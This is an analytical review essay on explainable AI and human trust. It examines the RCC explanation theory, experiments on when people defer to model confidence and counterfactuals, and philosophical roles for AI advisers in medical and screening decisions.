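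This setting is different because each recommendation is one step in a longer plan. Researchers often use a simple simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The taxi may drive away from the passenger to get around a wall, and its current position doesn't explain the move because the benefit comes several steps later.

A constructive explanation puts that reason into words. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* does this for the taxi, explaining both why it chose an action and why it did not choose another. Moll co-wrote the paper, and Dorsch and Moll call it an ally of the RCC approach. A human study then compared these explanations with those from other methods, and with showing only the chosen action, to see whether they increased people's understanding and trust.

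A supportive explanation gives the user material to work out the reason herself, for instance by highlighting the parts of a screen that influenced the AI's choice or replaying important moments. Prototypes work similarly. This suits someone who knows the field well and might notice what a summary leaves out, but she may also infer a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

Some work in this area resembled RCC before the term existed. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments by Pynadath and colleagues in which a simulated robot scanned buildings and advised people whether to put on armour before going in. Their framework covered the robot's plans, its reasoning, the outcomes it predicted and, optionally, its uncertainty. This is close to giving reasons and confidence, but the framework does not explicitly include counterfactuals.

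*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that counterfactuals are still rare in reinforcement learning compared with supervised learning. One obstacle is that two situations can look similar but be far apart in practice. For example, a taxi on the other side of a wall is one square away on the map but might be ten moves away by road. Another is that the same action does not always have the same result. *RACCER* therefore looks for alternatives that the system could reach and that would produce the other outcome with high certainty. In a user study, its explanations helped people understand and predict the system's behaviour.

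Confidence appears to be the least developed part. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the review, reports that researchers often use the same measure for a system's confidence and the importance of the situation. One such measure is the gap in value between the best action and the next best, where an action's value is the total reward the system predicts will follow from it. The gap is zero between two equally good roads, even if the system has driven both a thousand times and can predict exactly where they lead. It is huge when there is a cliff on one side, even if the system has been there only once and its estimates are poor. A user who reads the gap as confidence would therefore trust the system's poor estimates near the cliff more than its accurate predictions about the roads.

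Few of the reviewed studies measured people's decisions. Many instead asked people how satisfied they were, or whether they could predict the system's next action. But someone could correctly predict that a self-driving taxi will turn left without knowing whether it should.

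## What experiments show about explanations and decisions

Dorsch and Moll base the RCC approach on a few experiments published between 2018 and 2023. Nearly all used the same task, in which people see a model's guesses about strangers' incomes. Some of the experiments did not measure whether explanations led to better decisions.

### Guessing incomes with a model's help

In the income prediction task, a participant reads a short profile of a real person and guesses whether they earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. A model also predicts this from the same facts. The profiles come from a public dataset based on the 1994 US census. It records each person's age, education, occupation, marital status and whether they earned more than that amount, so the experimenter knows the right answer. Anyone can attempt the task, and mistakes harm nobody.

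Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran the experiment most relevant to the theory. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants saw profiles of people, each listing eight facts and showing, for each fact, how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned over 50,000 dollars. After 20 practice rounds, participants played 40 rounds for money, gaining five cents for a correct final answer and losing two cents for a wrong one.

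In each round, a participant first gave her own answer. She then saw some information about the model and chose between her answer and the model's. Afterwards, she learned whether each answer was right.

The researchers varied three things, which produced eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw how confident the model was. Half saw the model's prediction before choosing, while the rest had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. Half worked with a model that had no access to marital status, and knew that they had this information when the model didn't.

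### What switching measures

The switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which the participant switched from her own answer to the model's. For the blind groups, it is the share of all rounds that they handed over to the model. Zhang and colleagues also recorded an agreement percentage, the share of all rounds in which the final answer matched the model's. This is a looser measure of deference because it includes rounds where both gave the same answer from the start.

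Dorsch and Moll use the switch percentage, which is how often participants drop their own answer for the model's, as an objective sign of perceived trustworthiness. They note that it measures how often people defer to the system, not what they think of it. A participant may switch because she thinks highly of the model or poorly of her own guess. Dorsch and Moll count switching as epistemic trust, provided she has something to lose, such as a few cents.

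The switch percentage also doesn't show whether a screener was right to defer. In the earlier example of 100 calls, the screener who made 82 correct decisions gave way in 15 of the 20 disagreements where the tool was right and in three of the ten where she was right, so her switch percentage was 60. Another screener who gave way in eight of the 20 and all of the ten would have the same switch percentage but would make only 68 correct decisions.

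A rise in the overall switch percentage is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. Whether people switch more when the model is more likely to be right is more informative. To test this, Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of profiles from five bands of model confidence, from 50 to 100 percent. They had checked that the model's confidence was well calibrated, so participants who switched more in the higher bands were relying on the model more appropriately.

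### Confidence improved calibration but not accuracy

Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often overall than those who did not (p = 0.035). They switched significantly more often when confidence was above 80 percent, but seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60 percent. Participants who did not see the model's confidence switched at about the same rate whether it was high or low.

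None of this made the final answers significantly more accurate, so Zhang and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that it would. Dorsch and Deroy mistakenly cite the experiment as evidence that reliability scores lead to higher accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) and Dorsch and Moll both report the result correctly. The experiment does support Dorsch and Deroy's other claim, that such scores help people calibrate their reliance, although it used probabilities for single predictions and not F1-scores.

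Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason why people could rely on a model more sensibly and gain nothing, which is that the same profiles were hard for both. On average, the participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, and the model was more accurate in every band.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the profiles are easy and half are hard. The model is right on 90 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones, while a participant alone is right on 80 and 52 percent. If she follows the model when it is confident and relies on her own judgment when it is not, she gets 71 percent right. If she always defers, she gets 72.5 percent. Always deferring works better because she is slightly less accurate than the model even on the hard profiles, where its low confidence correctly signals that it is weak.

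The participants who knew about marital status did not gain much from it either, because the model without that fact was right 83 percent of the time on ordinary test profiles, compared with 84 percent for the full model. A screener who has just spoken to a caller may know something far more useful.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) also found no gain from confidence alone, in a larger experiment with 289 usable participants. Each profile contained five facts, and the researchers chose profiles on which the model was right 70 percent of the time. Each participant answered 20 profiles alone, then another 20 under one of five conditions.

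| What participants saw | Accuracy on the last 20 profiles |
|---|---|
| No advice | 72.1% |
| The recommendation and the model's confidence | 72.0% |
| The recommendation, with estimates of the model's and their own chance of being right | 75.8% |
| The recommendation, but only after giving their own answer if their estimated chance was higher | 76.7% |
| A feature explanation, with the recommendation hidden if their estimated chance was higher | 75.4% |

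People who saw the model's confidence agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. This follows partly from what calibration means. In each batch, the model was highly confident about ten profiles and right about eight of them, so anyone who always followed its confident advice would accept two mistakes. When the model was confident and wrong, people who saw only its confidence did worse than those who also saw estimates of their own chances of being right.

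The software derived simple rules from a participant's first 20 answers and let her edit the rules. To estimate her chance of being right about each new profile, it found ten similar people whose incomes were known and checked how often her rules would have given the right answer. The researchers used this method because, in a small preliminary study, people's confidence had no significant relationship to their accuracy.

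This suggests that RCC leaves out how reliable the user's own judgment is. If a tool is 70 percent confident, a screener who would be right 60 percent of the time should follow it, but one who would be right 80 percent of the time should not. The story of the two hikers assumes that you know how far to rely on your own experience.

Dorsch and Moll conclude instead from this experiment that people over-relied on confidence only when it appeared without reasoning, and that designers can therefore reduce overreliance by pairing confidence with explanations. The experiment did not test that pairing. The one group that saw explanations got them from LIME, which produces the kind of feature display that Dorsch and Moll consider least suitable for professionals, and the software also hid the model's answer from this group part of the time. Most of the group said that not seeing an answer had made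 them think for themselves. This hurt the group on profiles where the model had low confidence but was right, and they did worse there than people who saw confidence alone.

Their other suggestion, that a system should show its confidence only after people have decided for themselves, has better support. The condition that sometimes asked for people's own answers first was the only one that clearly did better than showing confidence alone (p = 0.027). The differences for the other two conditions were marginally significant (p = 0.078 for both).

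*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes two further experiments that complicate the case for reporting a model's confidence. In one, researchers varied the accuracy they stated for a model, the accuracy people saw for themselves, and the confidence attached to each prediction. Confidence affected trust much less than either kind of accuracy did, which is a further reason to add a track record to Dorsch and Moll's list. In the other, people made more accurate decisions when a model appeared more confident than it really was. This can happen when people underuse a model that is better than they are, because overstated confidence leads them to rely on it more. The result is awkward for a theory that recommends sound epistemic practices partly because they work, since overstating confidence is unsound but improved people's decisions.

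### Feature graphs and worked examples

Dorsch and Moll's doubts about feature graphs come mainly from a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which participants saw a feature graph made with SHAP. The graph did not change how often they switched, and they switched no more often when the model was confident than when it was not. Their accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly.

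Only nine people took part. The researchers compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen the model's confidence and nine who had seen neither confidence nor graphs, so the evidence here that confidence works better than feature graphs comes from 27 people. The three groups did not differ significantly on the looser agreement measure. The large gap in switching between the confidence and graph groups (p < 0.001) is probably not due to chance, but it comes from one chart design and one task.

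Dorsch and Moll also credit the success of confidence partly to its "propositional format", meaning that participants read a sentence saying how many times out of ten the model's prediction was correct on similar individuals. No participant saw the same probability as a bar or a bare number, so the result cannot show that the sentence format made the difference.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chart also failed because it looked reasonable even when the model's confidence was low. In two of their low-confidence examples, marital status had the longest bar. Marital status is a sensible factor for predicting income, and it would have appeared in many of the high-confidence predictions too. A participant who checked whether the top reason made sense would have approved of both the low-confidence and the high-confidence predictions.

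Other researchers did find that explanations improved people's decisions. In Lai and Tan's (2019) study of spotting deceptive text, the model was right 87 percent of the time and people alone were right 51 percent of the time. Explanations raised both people's trust in the model and their accuracy. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, people became more willing to accept the model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones. When a model is this much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to defer to it will raise their accuracy.

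Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on AI. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to think aloud while they used two types of explanation on two prediction tasks. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance and did not improve decisions. People did better with example-based explanations, which showed them similar cases, than with feature-based ones.

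According to Dorsch and Moll, the participants reasoned explicitly through the examples and looked for evidence, whereas the feature graphs had tended to anchor them on the model's answer. This is some of the best support for their view because it concerns both people's decisions and how they reached them. But it supports one kind of reason over another and does not show that giving reasons helps in general.

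Dorsch and Moll also cite a 2019 study by Weerts and colleagues, in which people took a feature graph as support for the prediction when it matched their intuitions, and as a sign that the model should be less confident when it did not. Dorsch and Moll worry that this is a bias, since an intuitive graph may be inaccurate. In a professional it could be a strength, because she is there to contribute her knowledge of which facts should count against a family.

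### Counterfactuals and the model's confidence

*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that Dorsch and Moll rely on for counterfactuals. The researchers recruited 180 people on Mechanical Turk. Half worked with income profiles, and half with profiles of employees who might leave their company. In each half, 30 people saw counterfactuals in a table, 30 saw them as a graph, and 30 saw no explanation.

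One income profile described a 34-year-old service worker who was divorced or widowed. The model predicted an income below 50,000 dollars with 91.5 percent confidence. According to the table, its confidence would fall to 43.6 percent if the worker were married, and rise to 94.4 percent if the worker had never married. (Dorsch and Moll describe the change the wrong way round, with confidence falling as "Married" becomes "Divorced".)

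Participants looked at three profiles and, rather than guessing anyone's income, picked the one they thought the model would be most confident about. They gained one point if they were right and lost two if they were wrong. Those who had seen counterfactuals scored significantly higher in both halves of the experiment. They also rated the model higher on a ten-point trust scale.

Le and colleagues leave the effect of the counterfactuals on decisions to future studies, and their participants had no answers of their own to switch from. Dorsch and Moll nevertheless report that the counterfactuals improved accuracy and increased the switch percentage. They also conclude that counterfactuals work best as graphs, but graphs produced more trust and satisfaction than tables only with the income profiles, not with the employee profiles, and did not significantly improve understanding with either.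 In a later paper, *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) add that people used the two formats quite differently, and recommend each for different situations.

Dorsch and Deroy describe the 2022 result more accurately when they say that counterfactuals increased understanding of the scores, but even that claim needs qualifying. In the paper's example question, the three people differ only in marital status, and the example table already shows which marital status gives the highest confidence. Participants may have been reading off an answer more than grasping how the model worked. The comparison group saw the prediction without any confidence figures, so the experiment also cannot separate the benefit of counterfactuals from the benefit of seeing confidence figures at all.

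The confidence figures are unusual too. Le and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers. If *P* is the probability of one answer, then

$$\text{confidence} = |2P - 1|$$

A confidence of 43.6 percent therefore means that the model gives its answer a probability of about 72 percent. A reader who took the figure as the chance of being right would think the prediction was more likely wrong than right. Because the researchers wanted to explain confidence alone, they searched only for changes that left the prediction the same. The RCC template instead calls for a counterfactual that reverses the recommendation, which is probably more useful to a screener.

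There is some evidence for explanations that name the few facts whose change could flip a model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues on whether people can recognise an unfair model. In that study, these explanations alarmed people more than lists of every fact's contribution did, and helped them more in judging fairness.

### Predicting what the model will do

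The remaining experiments tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, which researchers call simulatability. Dorsch and Moll report that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced Anchors in 2018, found that its if-then rules improved people's accuracy and confidence more than LIME did. Dorsch and Moll first present this as a gain in participants' accuracy and only later call it a test of simulatability, although predicting an output is different from judging whether it is right.

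Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested Anchors again, along with four other methods. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. The students worked with income profiles or film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative.

In the forward test, students studied examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. Any improvement between the two rounds should come from the explanations.

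Here is the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income profiles | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Path to the opposite prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
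| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results with an asterisk are statistically significant, and in 20 comparisons chance alone would produce one significant result on average. The margins of error range from about 8 to 13 points. LIME had a detectable effect on income profiles and Anchors did not, but this does not show that LIME is better than Anchors.

Dorsch and Moll regard feature weights as opaque, so they have to explain why the weights did well here. They say that these students had the technical training to read them, which is plausible. They also have to explain why Anchors did not repeat its earlier success. The only explanation they offer is how the rules looked on the page, since Ribeiro and colleagues had labelled the "if" and "then" parts clearly.

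But Hase and Bansal name two other differences. They chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, so that students could not do well by guessing the true answer. They also required a prediction for every case. Suppose a rule applies to ten cases out of 100. A student who answers only those ten and gets nine right scores 90 percent. If she also has to answer the other 90 and gets 54 right, she scores 63 percent overall. A test that lets people skip cases therefore favours precise rules with narrow coverage, such as those Anchors produces.

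Dorsch and Moll also propose that if-then rules suit the forward test and prototypes suit the counterfactual one. In one example from the experiment that fits their reasoning about rules, the Anchors rule for a film review depended on the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied when the altered review replaced that word with "teary". Across all the cases, however, Anchors seemed to help more on the counterfactual test than on the forward test, though neither effect was clear. The results fit the prediction about prototypes better.

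In these experiments, the combination in the last row comes closest to testing RCC as a package. It included LIME's weights and predicted output, an Anchors rule, a set of changes that would flip the prediction, and the most similar prototype. These roughly cover confidence, reasons and counterfactuals, though in a far more technical form than Dorsch and Moll's template. Students rated the combination among the best explanations, but it did not clearly help them predict the model's output.

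More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly, though they do not claim to have ruled out a connection. Still, a designer who judged explanations by people's ratings might have chosen the combination. This matters for the theory because its conclusion is about how people perceive a system.

### From online participants to professionals

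Zhang and colleagues defend using laypeople in place of experts by pointing out that training brought the participants' accuracy to within about ten points of the model's, and that experiments with experts can be extremely expensive. They acknowledge that the task was contrived and that nobody would hold the participants responsible for their answers.

Some results are more likely than others to carry over to a doctor or a screener. A social worker without technical training is unlikely to be better than an online participant at adding up bars to work out how sure a model is, so that finding probably transfers. The finding that the model's confidence did not improve accuracy may not transfer, because it arose when people and the model struggled with the same cases. If the participant in the invented example were right on 75 percent of the hard profiles because she knew things the model did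 not, following the model only when it was confident would make her right 82.5 percent of the time, ten percentage points more than if she always deferred to it.

Conditions in the laboratory also seem more favorable than those in the office in other ways. Participants learned after every round whether they and the model had been right, so they could find out how often the model was right when its confidence was 90 percent. Allegheny's tool predicts what will happen over two years, and a screener who turns a call away may never hear how the family fared. The researchers had also made sure that the confidence figures were calibrated. A participant who overruled the model risked a few cents, while a supervisor who overrules a high-risk score has to write a justification and might have to defend it if a child is hurt.

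Dorsch and Moll mention evidence that people with limited knowledge of a domain tend to anchor on a model's predictions. They don't find this very worrying, since professionals are usually experts in their field. That may be right, but if expertise changes how people respond to a model, the favourable results from laypeople that they rely on may not hold for experts.

Dorsch and Deroy can point out that Allegheny's screeners, who are professionals, put counterfactual explanations high on the list of improvements they want. This is a good reason to build and test such explanations, but weaker evidence that they would improve decisions, because the students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped.

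### Do the results favour the theory?

Dorsch and Moll argue that their theory explains these results and that theories based on mental models do not. But those theories had led researchers to expect two of the results. Le and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would help people build mental models, and took both their prediction task and their trust scale from Hoffman and colleagues, whom Dorsch and Moll cite as proponents of the mental-model theory. Zhang and colleagues introduced confidence to help people learn a model's error boundaries. They did not measure people's beliefs about those boundaries, however, so their results do not confirm the mental-model theory either.

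Anthropomorphism is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared a human-like presentation with a plain one. People in Zhang's experiment responded to an impersonal message about confidence, which suggests that a system can influence how people rely on it without sounding like a person or seeming like a partner. A calibrated probability may be useful in much the same way as a fuel gauge, which leads people to drive differently when it is low.

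The theory adds the idea of epistemic transparency, which holds that explanations work when people can use them in their ordinary ways of reasoning. Dorsch and Moll apply this idea flexibly to account for mixed results. They say feature graphs failed with untrained people because the graphs were opaque to them, but helped students whose training made the graphs manageable. They also say anchors succeeded when the rules had clear labels and failed when they did not. Each of these accounts could be true, but Dorsch and Moll arrived at them after seeing the results. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure how easily people can reason with an explanation first, and then use that measure to predict which explanations will improve decisions.

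Experiments could also test the format separately from the information. One group of professionals could see a calibrated probability as a sentence, another as a bare number and a third as a coloured bar. If the sentence helped people judge better when to rely on the prediction, that would favour Dorsch and Moll's account. If all three formats worked equally well, the information alone would be enough. Further groups could see the full RCC template, or an equally long text whose reasons had played no part in the prediction. The cases would have to include plenty of wrong advice, because both Ma's and Chen's experiments found that telling people more about a prediction could make them more likely to accept a mistaken one. If researchers measured only how often people switched to the AI's advice, they would count those mistakes as successes.

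## Tool, adviser, authority or teammate

The income experiments measured how often people deferred to a model. How far a professional should defer is a separate question, and the answer seems to depend on what kind of adviser the system is. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several roles for these systems, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same case.

A radiologist examines a chest scan and sees no tumour. A system that has analysed the same image reports one with 85 percent confidence. She can clear the patient, order another scan in a few weeks, or send him for a biopsy.

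Even if the 85 percent is calibrated, it is an average over every scan that gets that figure, including those where she would have seen the tumour too. Tumours should be rarer among scans where she sees nothing, so 85 percent is not the chance that this patient has one. Suppose the hospital has followed up its past disagreements of this kind and found a tumour in 40 percent of them.

### An instrument

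*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute over tools and teammates to the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a computer that would join people in making decisions as a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to augment human intellect under human control. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, takes Engelbart's side in *Can AI Make the Team?* in Communications of the ACM. He thinks calling AI a partner anthropomorphises it, and that only its answers matter.

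On this view, the 85 percent is an instrument reading, and the radiologist should give it whatever weight the instrument's record supports. The best argument for the view is that people already know how to use instruments that outperform them at one task. They find out how often the readings are wrong, and in what conditions, without judging the instrument's intelligence or motives.

A user can call the system a tool and still give its output a lot of weight. A pilot flying through cloud, for example, learns to follow her instruments even when her sense of balance conflicts with them.

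Official guidance gives the human the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, and the World Health Organization wants the same for clinicians. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that such rules permit overruling without specifying when it is right. They mention the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, which crashed in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system, seriously injuring five people.

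### A peer

Epistemic peers are people who are about equally likely to be right on some question, usually because they have similar evidence and ability. The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal weight view, on which each peer should give the other's judgement as much weight as her own. If two equally good readers disagree about a scan, at least one is wrong, and neither reader's judgement is more likely to be right just because it is her own.

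A simple way to apply this is to average the two estimates. If the radiologist put the chance of a tumour at 10 percent before she saw the report, averaging that with 85 percent gives 47.5 percent, and she should no longer be willing to clear the patient.

Elga also calls an adviser your epistemic superior if the adviser is more than 50 percent likely to be right when the two of you disagree. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) applies this test to medical AI. In the hospital's records the system was right in 40 percent of these disagreements, which makes it slightly inferior to the radiologist. But she would be reckless to clear someone who has a 40 percent chance of a tumour. Her decision should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as with a call to the Allegheny hotline.

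Pozzi and colleagues doubt that "peer" fits an AI system at all. Philosophers define peers partly by intelligence and freedom from bias, and it is hard to say what either would mean for software. A doctor and an AI system also work from different evidence. In the paper's main example, an imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. The system has compared the patient with many similar ones, while the doctor has heard the patient describe bad experiences with these drugs and a fear of bleeding.

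Even if the system is not a peer, another doctor may be. Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that a second physician give an opinion whenever a diagnostic system contradicts the first, because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, and that the second doctor might suggest a third option. Neither objection matters much in the radiologist's case, since she usually has time to ask and the question of whether there is a tumour has only two answers. A bigger problem is that radiologists may tend to miss the same tumours. If the system is good at finding those tumours, a second radiologist will often repeat the first one's mistake.

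### An authority

An epistemic authority is someone you correctly recognise as much better placed than you to find out the truth in some field. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems could qualify. On the preemptionist view, such an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, while on the total evidence view you should weigh it together with them.

The argument for preemption is that if an authority has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own judgement will tend to pull you away from the better answer. Similarly, Grote and Berens (2020) think it would seem reasonable for a dermatologist to defer to an equally confident algorithm when the two disagree, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. On the preemptionist view, the radiologist should report a tumour and give no weight to the fact that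 she saw none.

A system with a better overall record than the radiologist may still be usually wrong in some kinds of disagreement with her. For example, it might nearly always be right when it clears a scan that worries her, but usually wrong when it reports a tumour she cannot see.

Lange has other objections to preemption. Users may assume that a very accurate system has already considered everything they know. The system shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that help people notice when a human expert is beyond her competence. And if the system gives only a verdict, a doctor who drops her own reasons has no others to replace them.

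Lange prefers the total evidence view and turns it into a rule: defer by default, but withhold deference in any of four situations.

- The question lies outside the field in which developers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

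The last of these is the most useful to the radiologist. If she knows that an operation two years ago left a scar on the patient's lung, and the system had only the image, she has reason not to defer to the system.

The condition about comparably reliable authorities is harder to apply, because she may be one herself. If she is, every disagreement suspends deference, so the rule never requires her to defer. Otherwise, the rule is preemption with exceptions. In both cases she either defers or does not, although Lange defines the view as one on which the output adds to her reasons. The rule does not specify how much the 85 percent should still count once she withholds deference.

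Lange thinks that few current systems meet the conditions for authority, but that narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation. People may be less selective about which systems they defer to. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* reports a survey of 610 people in which readiness to defer to AI correlated with general trust in automation, which is a poor guide to whether a particular system deserves deference.

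### A nudge

In *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, Hirmiz (2024) calls medical decision support systems "epistemic nudges" and argues that they are not superiors, inferiors or peers. In the longer dissertation version, Hirmiz argues that they are not superiors partly because they lack understanding. Hirmiz imagines a patient, Dan, who fears opioids after watching a close friend struggle with addiction. A system might account for the risk of dependence, but it would not understand why Dan's fear matters to the choice of treatment.

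A system can also lack information that its user has. Hirmiz compares this to a chess engine that marks your queen sacrifice as a blunder. You made the sacrifice because you knew your friend's whole strategy depends on keeping their own queen, and you won the game.

Hirmiz holds that when a clinician and the system disagree, she has reason to pause and reassess both results, whether or not she then changes her mind, and that if she ignores the disagreement, she fails to meet a burden of proof. The radiologist should therefore go back to the scan first. This is sensible, and it lets her benefit from the system without anyone having to settle how it ranks against her.

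However, it does not help her much. She would look again whether the report gave 55 percent confidence or 99 percent, and she would still have to decide what to do if she saw nothing the second time. The argument about understanding also seems stronger for choosing treatments, where a patient's values matter, than for detecting tumours. People can be right to act on a detector that does not understand what it detects, as they do when they leave a building because a smoke alarm goes off.

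"Nudge" is a slightly unfortunate name, because in public policy it means framing choices to steer people towards an option someone thinks is good for them. Koralus (2025) warns in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that large-scale nudging by AI threatens autonomy, and *Credible LLMs* requires that an AI adviser not nudge. A prompt to look again is fairly harmless by this standard, but a screen with the "agree with the system" button preselected would be a nudge in the sense these critics dislike.

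A framework on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute does give a rule for who decides. It distinguishes six situations by combining three levels of machine confidence with whether the human or the machine has the better record. If the human has the better record and the machine is not confident, the human decides without any nudge. If the machine has the better record and is highly confident, it can decide without consulting the human. In the other four situations, the machine nudges the human in various ways. The radiologist's position would depend on whether 85 percent counts as high confidence, which somebody has to decide in advance. If it does and her record is worse than the system's, the system could make the decision and would no longer be an adviser.

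### A teammate

Engineers and psychologists still disagree about Licklider's alternative. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it, titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

The strongest case for calling AI a real team member is that teams already include members without human abilities. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a forum post for researchers who study human-machine teams, gives the example of search and rescue dogs. The dog does a part of the job that nobody else can do, and the others adjust their work to it. If that is enough for membership, a capable AI system could qualify without the joint responsibility that a full partner needs. Opponents reply that AI systems lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness.

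Suppose the dog signals at a pile of rubble where its handler sees no sign of life. The team digs because dogs like this one have usually been right, and it would dig for a heat sensor with the same record. The dog's place on the team gives them no extra reason to trust the signal. Licklider's version, which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes as a co-equal partnership, would presumably give the system's view as much weight as the person's, which in a disagreement means treating the system as a peer.

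A radiologist discussing a scan with a human teammate would mention the scar, ask what the teammate had seen, and expect to hear about any doubts. A system that returns only a number cannot take part in this discussion, so it is mostly up to designers to make the teammate role possible.

Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist profiled in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, says her recent work suggests that the label "teammate" may make people less willing to work with AI agents. She thinks it could leave employees feeling that the organisation devalues them. A more sociable design, on the other hand, could lead people to trust AI too much. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which trust rises but decisions don't improve.

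### Where the roles differ

The table applies each role to two versions of the case. In the first, the radiologist and the system have only the image. In the second, she also knows about the scar.

| Role | Only the image | She also knows about the scar |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Weigh the report by its record | Discount it if scars have caused false alarms |
| Peer | Move about halfway towards it | Move less, since she has more evidence |
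| Authority, preemption | Report a tumour | Report a tumour |
| Authority, Lange's rule | Defer, unless she is about as reliable | Withhold deference and weigh the evidence |
| Nudge | Pause and reassess | Pause and reassess, with the scar in mind |
| Teammate | Talk it over | Mention the scar and ask again |
| Quasi-partner | Ask what the report depends on | Ask whether it depends on the scarred area |

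Preemption differs from the other roles, especially in the second version. Its defenders could say that a system without the patient's surgical history is not an authority on this scan, but that brings them close to Lange's position. Under most of the other roles, she does much the same thing. She looks again, takes what she knows into account, and probably orders another scan if she is still unsure.

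That similarity depends on her having an easy and safe middle option. If she had to choose at once between operating and sending the patient home, "pause and reassess" would not help much, and moving halfway would leave her close to even odds. But middle options are more common than a yes-or-no output suggests. Pozzi and colleagues note that the doctor in their example could choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed. They think that both sides in such a disagreement can be partly right, and that it does not always have to be resolved by choosing one side.

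### What "quasi-partner" adds

The theory of quasi-partnership is mainly about how a system should explain itself. Under the RCC template, the report might read:

> The recommendation is to report a tumour (confidence 85) because of a dense spot near the top of the left lung. Without the spot, confidence in a tumour would drop to 10, and the recommendation would be to clear the patient (confidence 90).

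The radiologist now knows where to look. If the spot lies on the scar, she has found a consideration that the system may have missed, as Lange's last condition requires. If she sees a growth there that she had overlooked, she can change her mind for reasons of her own. None of the other roles specifies this information, though several need it. But an instrument with the same display would help her just as much.

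Suppose she looks at the spot and still thinks it is a blood vessel. The theory has no rule for how much weight the report then deserves. The goal of appropriate reliance does not help, because she cannot tell whether the advice is right. In a footnote, Dorsch and Moll treat the model as an expert authority whose confidence is normally a reason to believe its prediction, but they do not say how strong that reason is compared with a specialist's own judgement. The hospital's 40 percent figure would help her more than anything in the template.

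Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, argue that experts should explain themselves to anyone who asks but need not do so every time. We leave a car with a mechanic and collect it later without reasoning through the repair together. This suggests that a well-validated system could show its reasons only on request. But the comparison fits patients better than radiologists, because a car owner seldom knows enough to correct the mechanic.

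"Quasi" may be more useful as a way of reasoning about AI than as the name of a role. Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), proposes treating AI systems as if they were people giving testimony, while using words like "testimony" only within the model. Bell bases this on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, and lists ways in which AI systems do and do not resemble human testifiers. A conclusion about people can then carry over to AI if it depends only on features that both share. For example, a good record supports relying on an AI system for the same reason it supports relying on a human expert. We also have reason to believe a colleague because she would lose her reputation by giving careless advice, but that reason does not carry over to AI. Bell defends the "as though" more fully than Dorsch and Moll do.

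### Advisers that agree too readily

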